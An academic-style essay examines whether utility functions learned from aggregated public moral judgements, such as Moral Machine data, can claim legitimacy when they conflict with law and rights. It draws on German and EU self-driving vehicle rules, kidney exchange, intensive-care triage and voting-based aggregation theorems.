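# Learned moral preferences and legal rights: what legitimacy an aggregated utility function can claim

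## Learned utility functions, rights and legitimacy

If a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can only hit a child or swerve into an older man, a model fitted to the public's answers about such cases picks the swerve, because most respondents would spare the child. But according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), German road traffic law forbids the car's accident-avoidance system from weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age.

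Engineers can now combine many people's answers to moral dilemmas into a single rule for ranking outcomes, called a learned utility function, and install it in a machine. That rule can conflict with the law of the place where the machine operates, and with rights that people hold whether or not local law protects them. Which of the three should prevail, and what entitles it to do so, is a question about legitimacy. The question arises for cars, language models and the allocation of donor organs, and answering it requires some vocabulary from decision theory, law and political philosophy.

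### Utility functions and how machines learn them

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The number need not measure happiness or any other mental state. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the justification for using such numbers to representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function reproduces those preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in 1944. The axioms are demanding, and two of them matter for rights. Completeness requires the person to rank any two outcomes or count them equal. Continuity requires that no outcome be so bad that the person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability.

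The usual form is linear:

u(x) = w · f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_d f_d(x)

Here x is an outcome, f(x) lists its features as numbers, and w lists the weight of each feature. Suppose the features are the number of people spared and the number of children among them, with invented weights of 1 and 0.6. Sparing the older man scores 1 and sparing the child scores 1.6, so the car spares the child. Sparing two older men would score 2, so the car would spare them over one child. The weights act as exchange rates, so a child here counts for as much as 1.6 adults.

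In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) built a utility function from responses to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare. They reduced 24 descriptors of each dilemma to 18 features, including *young*, *old* and *doctor*, and called the weights a respondent gives these features "moral principles".

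Nobody asks the respondents for their weights. To learn w from choices, a researcher works backwards, on the assumption that people usually choose the option with the higher utility and do so more reliably the wider the gap:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

With the invented weights, the gap between child and older man is 0.6, so the formula predicts that the respondent spares the child about 65% of the time. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that make the respondent's actual choices most probable. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) uses a separate set of 24 weights for each of 137 Moral Machine users. Aggregation then combines many people's weights into one function, most simply by averaging them. Work on language models uses the same form, with features that describe a prompt together with a reply. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice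 Structure of Alignment* (2026), linear utility is the standard assumption in theoretical analyses of learning from human feedback.

Linear utility functions are used partly because richer ones require too much information from people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that if we assume only that more of a good feature is never worse, finding the best outcome for two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. Linear utilities required roughly 40 comparisons per participant. When language models were given the participants' answers and written explanations, none of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the linear one. This is good evidence that linear utilities predict people's choices, at least about transplant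 policy.

A learned utility function is limited evidence of what people believe. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine someone who must choose between their mother and a thousand strangers. This person may have no settled ranking, in which case completeness fails. If the survey forces a choice, the answer enters the data like any other, and the fitting procedure derives an exchange rate from it. This is one way an elicited preference, meaning what a person chose or said when asked, can differ from that person's considered judgement.

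Calling a utility function "learned" also understates the designer's influence, because whoever writes f decides which facts can carry weight. Every fact the designer includes, such as social status, will receive a weight, and collecting more answers cannot add a fact the designer left out, such as a victim's prior consent.

### Three conceptions of a right

A right is a claim that law or morality protects and that others must respect, within the limits the right itself allows, even when overriding it would bring more benefit overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, most theorists agree that rights have special force against other reasons. Theorists dispute how that force works, and the answer determines whether a weighted sum can represent a right.

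The American philosopher Robert Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that individuals have rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls "famously bold". He understood these rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as further goals to maximise. If killing one person would stop somebody else from killing five, an agent whose goal is to minimise killings would kill the one, but a constraint against killing would forbid it. A linear utility function cannot represent such a limit, because a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs any finite penalty for violating a right.

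A person who would refuse any gain that carried even a tiny chance of violating a right breaks the continuity axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply a utility function for that person, and there are no weights to fit. A designer can set the penalty for a violation so high that no realistic gain outweighs it, but the right then comes from the designer rather than from the public's choices. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would leave lawfulness out of the utility function and use it to limit the options among which an AI system may maximise, though they concede that this limit will not be absolute in practice.

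Not every constraint has to be absolute. Nozick left open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Alan Gewirth proposed an absolute right not to be the victim of a homicidal project, but the obvious objection is that killing one person to save a billion may be permissible. A right with a threshold that high still differs from a weight, because no gain below the threshold justifies violating the right, whereas even the smallest gain counts against a weight.

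Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, compared rights to trumps. In his view, a right overrides a collective goal such as greater national wealth, as a trump beats any card of another suit. Trumps also rank among themselves, just as an ambulance with its siren on has priority over a driver who has the right of way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a related idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If the older man has a right of this kind to equal treatment, the decision-maker must exclude the public's wish to save the child rather than give it little weight. A linear function adds up every feature on its list, and it has no step at which a right excludes a feature before the addition unless the designer builds one into f.

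An aggregated utility function fits more easily with theories that allow rights to be balanced. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy holds that constitutional rights are principles, and that principles are "optimization requirements", which must be realised as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Courts apply them through a proportionality test, which *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) divides into three parts. Suitability rules out a measure that obstructs a principle without promoting any of the principles or goals it was adopted to serve. Necessity rules out a measure if a less intrusive one would serve the purpose equally well. Under proportionality in the narrower sense, the more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

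Alexy later wrote this comparison as a formula. Apart from a factor for the reliability of the evidence, the court multiplies each principle's general importance by how much is at stake for it in the case, then compares the products. A term wᵢfᵢ(x) is also a weight times a degree, so a function that trades every feature against every other suits this conception far better than Nozick's or Dworkin's. But unlike the function, whose learned weights are fixed and come without reasons, a court assesses the stakes afresh in each case and explains its decision.

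*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports two criticisms of balancing. The first is that it deprives rights of the legal force they ought to have. The second, which the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde pressed in the 1990s, is that proportionality review of statutes deprives the democratic process of its central role. A learned utility function looks worse on both counts, because it makes rights as negotiable as any other feature and moves the decision further from parliament than a court does.

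Some rights do not fit the linear form, whatever their strength, because they concern a whole pattern of decisions. Equal treatment is one example. Each choice to spare one group over another may look defensible by itself, even when the rule behind the choices puts nearly all the harm on a minority. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly global priorities of this kind cannot be detected from case-by-case comparisons, so collecting more such comparisons would not help even a researcher who suspected that these priorities existed.

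### Ordinary law, constitutional rights and moral rights

A legislature can pass and repeal ordinary law by its normal procedure. The German ban on weighing age is ordinary law, so parliament could vote to change it in response to surveys, as long as the constitution allowed the new rule. A constitutional right is one that ordinary legislation may not violate, and courts usually enforce it by refusing to apply the offending statute or by striking it down. Changing such a right normally takes a special majority, if the constitution permits change at all. A moral right, if it exists, does not depend on what any legal text says.

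A preference can conflict with ordinary law, a constitutional right or a moral right without conflicting with the other two. If most people want a car to cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, and the traffic code forbids it, their preference conflicts with ordinary law but not with anyone's rights. In a country with no relevant statute, a preference for sparing the young may break no specific rule, but an older man may still have a moral claim to equal treatment. In many countries, constitutional rights primarily bind the state, so a private manufacturer that programs age weights into its cars may violate no constitutional right, while a statute requiring manufacturers to do so might.

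A constitution also distributes authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a democratic constitution gives voters the power to elect legislators, legislators the power to enact laws, and judges the power to interpret those laws. Answering a survey about car crashes exercises none of these powers, even if the respondents are the same people as the voters.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and correctness

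A rule or decision-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a justified claim to settle a matter for people who disagree with the result. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people accept that it is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call the sociological sense "descriptive" in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, and point out that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. They expect such mistakes to be more common with automated systems, which look objective, often run on proprietary code, and become harder to question as daily life comes to depend on them.

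Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the sociological sense of legitimacy and thinks that regulators should pursue acceptance as an aim in its own right. His evidence is that social media platforms vastly widened access to speech but still faced a crisis over who had entitled a handful of firms to set the rules. Abiri disagrees with Stone and Mittelstadt about which sense deserves more study, but they agree that good performance does not amount to authorisation.

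Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a person who invests better than a friend, cares about the friend's welfare and follows every proper procedure. None of this entitles that person to manage the friend's finances. Legitimacy doesn't require correctness either, since a legitimate parliament can pass a mistaken statute that still binds those who voted against it. Conversely, apartheid South Africa had a good law against murder but no legitimate claim to rule.

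Showing that the car's utility function predicts public preferences gives evidence about its accuracy, while showing that people would tolerate cars that follow it gives evidence about its sociological legitimacy. Neither result establishes that the respondents, or the firm that fitted the weights, had the standing to decide for the older man. The firm's role is easy to overlook. Stone and Mittelstadt describe how Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk-assessment tool, gained influence over pretrial detention in the United States that had previously belonged to the state. In their view, a new relation of power like this needs its own legitimation through consent, democratic authorisation or public reason. Public reason means justification by considerations that citizens with different moral and religious views can all accept.

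Rights affect whether a decision is legitimate as well as whether it is correct. If a constitution gives a legislature power only within the limits set by certain rights, an act that violates those rights lacks authority, however many people support it.

### Four roles for a learned function

How much legitimacy a learned utility function needs depends on how it is used. Its most modest use is as evidence for lawmakers. Zilberstein and colleagues asked participants to compare the overall results of heart-transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after surgery and equity, and aggregated the answers into one utility function. Measured by that function, current US policy achieves 0.66 of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for the function achieves 0.95. Officials now reviewing the US rules can study those figures and still decide otherwise.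 The function must be accurate and based on answers from the right people, but the officials keep the authority to decide. Similarly, the United States already allocates donor lungs by a linear score with weights drawn from stakeholders' comparisons, and that score has authority because the transplant system adopted it.

A function could also act as a tie-breaker, ranking the options that remain once the law has ruled out the forbidden ones. But if two manoeuvres are equally lawful and each endangers one life, using age to choose between them would reintroduce a criterion that the German statute excludes. The designer must therefore remove the forbidden features from the function, along with any proxies for them.

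When the learned function serves as a default where the law is silent, it applies until a legislature sets a rule. The law is rarely silent, because general rules on negligence, homicide and discrimination apply to self-driving cars even if no statute mentions them. Where it is silent, the designer can claim something like permission only if lawmakers considered the question and deliberately left it open. If they never thought about it, people live under a rule that no public body has approved. A legislature could replace that rule later, but this is little help to someone the car hits in the meantime.

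The remaining role gives the function authority over the law, so that it prevails when the two conflict. The car in Germany would hit the older man, despite the statute, because the public's answers favour the child. Anyone defending this would have to explain how adding up answers gives the result more authority than an elected parliament and, where a constitutional right is at stake, more than the limits that bind parliament. Showing that the preference is widespread, stable and well considered would not be enough.

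## Where public preferences and the law conflict

The largest source of evidence on what people want from a self-driving car is the Moral Machine, the website whose users' answers Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned into a utility function. The site went online in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Some of the preferences it found match German and European vehicle law, and others conflict with it. The law is unclear on one of the strongest, the preference for saving more lives.

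### What the Moral Machine measured

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group of characters if it stays on course or another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 possible characters that include a baby, a pregnant woman, an executive and a homeless person.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random. The other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: humans and pets, more and fewer lives, young and old, men and women, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. In each of the 12, the software also randomly varies three more factors, for a total of nine: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

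Awad and colleagues summarised the influence of each factor as an average marginal component effect. For age, the calculation is:

effect of youth = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

Both probabilities are averages over the combinations of the other factors. The software sets those factors at random, so the difference between the probabilities reflects age alone. For example, young characters are no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally. The difference was 0.49. Since exactly one of the two groups survives, respondents spared the young group roughly 75% of the time and the old group roughly 25%.

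*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The largest is for sparing humans over pets (0.58), followed by sparing more lives (0.51) and sparing the young (0.49). Respondents also favoured pedestrians who cross legally over jaywalkers (0.35), people of higher social status (0.35), the fit (0.16) and women (0.12). They had slight preferences for pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and for staying on course over swerving (0.06).

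These effects are not utility function weights. The figure of 0.51 averages over dilemmas with one to four extra lives at stake, so its closeness to the figure for age doesn't mean that respondents would give up one extra life to save someone young.

The effects also vary by country. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, computed the nine effects for each, and grouped the countries with the most similar results. They found three clusters:

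- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern cluster, with Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among its members;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin American countries, France and several territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also have an unusually strong preference for women and for fit people. A manufacturer that fitted one function to the whole data set would therefore give youth more weight than Japanese respondents do and less than Latin Americans do. Respondents' own characteristics mattered far less than their cluster. Among the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion never reversed a preference.

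The sample is huge but self-selected. Visitors also had no option to treat both groups equally, which critics think may have inflated some of the effects. Awad and colleagues concede that their dilemmas are technologically unrealistic, because they assume the car can with certainty identify everyone and predict who will die.

### The German Ethics Commission

Germany had taken an official position before these results appeared. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member Ethics Commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, three of which directly concern dilemmas.

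Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property, which matches the strongest preference in the Moral Machine data. The Commission knew even this rule could lead to bad outcomes, since property damage might mean an oil spill or a failed power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule is technically feasible and should reduce harm in most cases.

Under Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. A human driver acts unlawfully by killing one person to save several others in an emergency, but a court may later find the driver not culpable. The Commission argued that such a judgement depends on the circumstances of the case and does not translate into a general instruction that a programmer writes in advance. Rule 8 does not specify what the programmer should write instead, even though the car will do something in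 every such case.

Germany's Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues note that this clashes with the public preference for sparing the young. They think a government that gives children no special status has to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, but they don't conclude that Germany should change the rule.

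The Commission contradicted itself on offsetting lives, meaning accepting some deaths to prevent more. Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but its next sentence allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

The Ethics Commission's explanation of the rule makes the difficulty worse. It first argues that a car may minimise the number of victims if the program lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who will be in the smaller group, so at that point the program is in everyone's interest, even that of the person the car eventually hits. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

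The Commission then refuses to draw that conclusion. It calls the individual "sacrosanct", denies that anyone has a duty to die for others, and classifies killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong without exception, a position close to the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft. One paragraph later, it suggests that if several lives are already in imminent danger, it may be reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people die. The Commission admits that it reached no consensus on this point and recommends further study.

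Suppose a car with failed brakes is heading for five people and could swerve into one person at the roadside instead. The vaccination argument supports swerving, but the claim that the individual is sacrosanct rules it out. To apply the exception for people already in danger, someone must first decide whether the person at the roadside counts as in danger.

One way to reconcile the passages is to let a car minimise deaths among the people already in its path but forbid it to steer at a bystander. This would fit another part of Rule 9, which bars those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. But the vaccination argument does not support this limit, because bystanders may also be safer overall if cars minimise deaths.

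The vaccination argument also has a weakness, because it requires that everyone benefit equally. People who usually walk or cycle alone will more often be in the smaller group, and bus passengers in the larger one. A rule of saving the greater number could therefore lower the total risk without lowering everyone's risk equally.

### What became law

The Commission's rules were not binding. Parliament turned some of them into law in 2021, when it added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The provision remains in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official text of the Act as amended in May 2026. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, a car's accident-avoidance system must:

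- aim to avoid and reduce harm;
- take account of the importance of different legal interests, with human life as the highest priority;
- apply no further weighting by personal characteristics if the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The ban covers more than the examples in Rule 9, because "personal characteristics" is a general term that also includes social status. But the ban is in Section 1e, which applies only to cars that operate without a driver in an approved area. Section 1a, which covers automated cars with a driver who can take over, contains no equivalent rule.

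A manufacturer that installed a learned weight for age would have trouble getting its car approved. It must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the requirements of section 1e(2). The accompanying decree, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the manufacturer to give the Authority access to its software and algorithms on request. The Authority must revoke the permit of a car that no longer complies. However, the decree lets the Authority grant exemptions from section 1e for trials.

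The decree also prohibits a car from treating the protection of people outside as less important when it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering those people. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The rule does not stop a car from favoring pedestrians over passengers, so it is compatible with the public's slight preference for pedestrians.

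EU law is similar. Annex II of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the type-approval of fully automated vehicles, bans weighting by personal characteristics and contains the same rule on occupants. Under the annex, the car's strategy should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. This presumably refers to people who aren't protected by a vehicle body, such as cyclists. If it also covered physical frailty, manufacturers would have to consider a trait closely related to age while ignoring age itself.

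Neither the German statute nor the EU regulation specifies whether a car may kill one person to save five. The German parliament left out the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting lives, but it did not require cars to save the greater number. A manufacturer could argue that a system designed to reduce harm should choose the option with fewer deaths. Most German legal scholars would reply that the constitutional guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting lives.

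German criminal law strengthens that reply. Necessity justifies an otherwise criminal act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms, and on the prevailing view five lives do not outweigh one. Others answer that this doctrine concerns an individual who acts in an emergency against identifiable people. They argue that a programmer writes the code months or years before any crash, when no particular bystander yet has a claim to be left alone. Parliament did not choose between these positions. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission also declined to prescribe a solution and called for public involvement.

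Rules elsewhere are less specific. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not tell manufacturers how to choose between victims. As of 2023, neither federal nor state law in the United States regulated such choices. In Arizona, for instance, a car must reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, meaning that it must reduce the risk of a crash. An age weight that a German regulator would reject might therefore break no vehicle-specific rule in Arizona, though general rules on liability and discrimination would still apply.

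The table compares each of the nine preferences with the German and EU vehicle rules.

| Public preference | Effect | German and EU vehicle rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Human life has the highest priority | Agreement |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | A general duty to reduce harm, but no rule on offsetting lives | Silence |
| Young over old | 0.49 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Prohibition |
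| Legal crossing over jaywalking | 0.35 | No rule on the victim's own fault | Silence |
| High over low status | 0.35 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Prohibition |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Prohibition |
| Women over men | 0.12 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Prohibition |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | People outside may not rank below occupants | Agreement, though the rule does not require priority for pedestrians |
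| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | A duty to swerve if this avoids a collision and endangers nobody | Silence where every option endangers someone |

The entry for jaywalking is the least certain. The ban probably doesn't cover it, because crossing on red is an action rather than a characteristic, but neither text defines the term.

### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public preferences to break these ties.

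They described imaginary patients by age (30 or 70), drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). This gave eight types of patient. They then asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, which of two patients should receive a kidney. From the answers they estimated a score s for each type with the Bradley–Terry model:

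P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the choice formula from the previous section, rewritten with s = e^u. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1. An otherwise identical 70-year-old scored about 0.07, so the model predicts that about 93% of choices between the two would favour the younger patient. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer scored about 0.003.

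Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, so the algorithm still arranged as many transplants as possible in each round of matching. But in simulations, low-scoring groups of patients received fewer kidneys than under the standard algorithm. The difference was mainly among patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

US law allows more use of age in allocating kidneys than German law allows in self-driving cars. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars age discrimination in federally funded programmes, but it lets a programme consider age when necessary for its normal operation or its statutory purpose. The national rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors openly consider age. Since 2014, they have used a score for expected survival after a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Adults with the best scores get priority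 for the kidneys likely to last longest.

Disability law is stricter about the reasons for a decision. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 protects disabled people in federally funded programmes, and in 2024 the US health department added a rule against denying treatment because of a belief that a disabled person's life has less value. Cancer in remission can count as a disability under US law if it would substantially limit a major life activity when active. A transplant programme could still consider a patient's cancer history if it affected the transplant's chances of success, but not as a sign that the patient deserved a kidney less.

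A learned score does not show the reasons behind it. Some of the 289 workers may have chosen the younger patient because a kidney would benefit that patient for longer, and others because they thought a young life mattered more. Both kinds of answer raise the same score. Before adopting the scores, a US programme would need medical evidence that each feature predicts benefit. With that evidence, it could set the weights from clinical data and would have less need for the survey.

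### Intensive-care triage

Triage means deciding who receives treatment when there is not enough for everyone. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson and colleagues (2020) asked 763 people in the UK which of two imagined COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator. Most respondents favoured the patient with the better chance of survival (72% to 93%, depending on the size of the difference). Most also favoured the younger patient (71% to 79%) and the less frail one (60% to 69%). Respondents could choose to toss a coin instead, an option that visitors to the Moral Machine did not have, so the preference for youth does not depend on forcing people to choose between the patients.

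In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by people with disabilities, who feared that doctors would pass them over in triage. The Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the Court held that parliament had violated this provision by doing nothing to protect disabled patients in triage. It accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, but saw a danger that doctors might treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects or confuse that chance with long-term life expectancy.

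The ruling therefore permits the most widely shared preference in the British survey, which was to favour the patient more likely to survive, but it limits the use of frailty. Frailty and survival overlap as criteria, because frailty often reduces a patient's chance of surviving intensive care. A function fitted to the survey answers could give frailty a weight both because it predicts death and because respondents value frail patients less, and only the first reason is compatible with the ruling.

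Germany's parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which based allocation on the current, short-term probability of survival and excluded age, disability and degree of frailty as criteria. It also barred doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. In the British survey, between 58% and 86% of respondents were willing to allow such a withdrawal. Comparing British opinion with German law doesn't establish that Germans disagreed with their parliament, but it does show how far a preference for saving the likelier survivor can depart from a rule that protects patients already in treatment.

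In September 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down the triage rules in section 5c after doctors challenged them. The Court held that the rules interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession. It also held that the federal parliament lacked the power to make them, because its authority over infectious diseases covers measures to fight an epidemic but not the allocation of scarce treatment during one. The ruling left legislation on triage mainly to the German states. It did not permit doctors to discriminate against disabled patients, and it did not revive public preference as an alternative source of rules.

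This conflict is purely about authority. An elected parliament had adopted criteria close to those the Court had accepted four years earlier, but the rules still failed because the power to make them belonged to a different legislature.

### Who people are and how many there are

In decisions about self-driving cars, kidney exchange and intensive care, public preferences and the law conflict mainly over personal characteristics. Respondents give weight to age, health and status, but the law either excludes these characteristics or allows them only as evidence of something else, such as the chance that a treatment will work.

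Most respondents want to save more people. The law has no settled rule against that aim, but what it allows depends on how they are saved. A kidney exchange can maximise transplants because no patient loses a kidney they already have. A German doctor with two free ventilators and five equally urgent patients can treat two of them without committing a crime against the other three. A car that swerves into one person to save five kills someone who would otherwise have lived, and German and EU vehicle law contain no express rule for that case.

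## The case for letting aggregated judgements decide

Where the law doesn't settle whom a car should save, somebody still has to decide in advance what the car will do. On one view, the designers should collect many people's judgements about such cases and have the car do whatever those judgements favour overall, rather than leave the choice to a single engineer, firm or committee.

The idea took its present form in 2017, when *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, suggested learning a model of each person's moral values and deciding by a vote based on those models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues then built such a system from Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Researchers now call the approach "virtual democracy", which *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential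 Decision Making* (2023) defines as feeding predicted preferences into a voting rule.

### How the voting-based system works

The system has four steps: data collection, learning, summarisation and aggregation.

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 per visitor. They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as girls, male athletes or dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

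In the learning step, each visitor (or "voter") gets a separate set of weights, β. If x and z are two outcomes, the model predicts the voter's choice with this formula:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The product β · (x − z) is the gap in utility between the outcomes, and Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The curve closely resembles the logistic curve that Kim and colleagues used. The model assumes that a voter's impression of each outcome equals its true utility for that voter plus random noise, and that the voter picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment.

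If the voter chose x₁ over z₁, x₂ over z₂ and so on, the computer fits β by maximising

log Φ(β · (x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β · (x₂ − z₂)) + …

This sum is concave, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. That makes it practical to repeat the calculation for 1.3 million people.

A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the summarisation step replaces them with their average:

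β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

In the aggregation step, the car calculates β̄ · x for each option it still has and chooses the highest.

An invented example with three voters and three features shows the arithmetic. The first three columns give each voter's weights, and the last two give the resulting scores for saving one child and for saving two old people.

| | Each life | Being a child | Being old | One child | Two old people |
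|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Voter B | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Voter C | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With the averaged weights, the child scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the two old people score 2 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 1.6, so the car saves the child. Voter A would have saved the old people. If there were four old people, they would score 3.2 and the car would save them instead.

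### What the theorem proves

If this procedure is a form of voting, it needs a voting rule. Plurality counts first choices, the Borda count awards points according to each option's place in a ranking, and Copeland's rule counts the head-to-head contests each option wins. These rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so the person who chooses the rule may also determine the outcome.

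Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within their model, the choice of rule makes no difference. They treat the averaged weights as the description of an entire electorate. Each member ranks the options by β̄ · x plus noise, and the noise is independent and of equal size for every option. In that electorate, the option with the highest averaged utility wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule with three properties:

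- anonymity: the rule ignores who cast which ballot;
- neutrality: the rule treats all options alike;
- monotonicity: moving an option up the ballots never hurts it or helps its rivals.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify, as do most other familiar rules.

To prove this, suppose the child has a higher averaged utility than the two old people. Then any ballot that ranks the child above the old people is at least as common as the same ballot with the two swapped. Now suppose a rule picks the old people and rejects the child. If we swap the two options on the surplus ballots in the child's favour, this can only help the old people, so by monotonicity the child still loses. But the new election is the old one with the two options' names exchanged, so by neutrality the child must now win. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

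A further theorem shows that the Borda count and Copeland's rule are stable, meaning that removing a losing option doesn't change which of the remaining options wins. This matters for a car whose sensors may rule out a manoeuvre at the last moment. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend both results to more voting rules and more kinds of noise. They think the agreement among rules helps a designer justify the machine's decision, because the designer can cite the merits of each rule.

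That overstates what the theorem can justify, because it doesn't apply to the three voters in the table. Suppose the car can save either one child or a group of one adult and two old people. With the averaged weights, the group scores 2.6 and the child 2.5, so the car saves the group. But voter B prefers the child by 2.3 to 2.0 and voter C by 3.4 to 2.2, so a majority vote would save the child. The average favors the group because voter A prefers it by 3.6 to 1.8, which outweighs the other two voters' preferences combined.

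The theorem allows this because it assumes an imaginary electorate whose members share the same underlying utilities and differ only through noise. Averaging removes the real disagreement among A, B and C before any voting rule applies, and the theorem does not justify settling disagreement that way.

Noothigattu and colleagues found that their averaged model made the same choice as a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of Moral Machine test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that averaging is a fair shortcut for a Borda count of the learned models, though any mistake in those models would affect both methods.

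Averaging also requires that voters' weights be comparable. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a person who always saves the child receives a larger weight for children than a person who usually does. The larger weight pulls the average further, so the first person may have more influence simply by answering more consistently, whether or not they care more. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to the kidney-exchange study by Freedman and colleagues: if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

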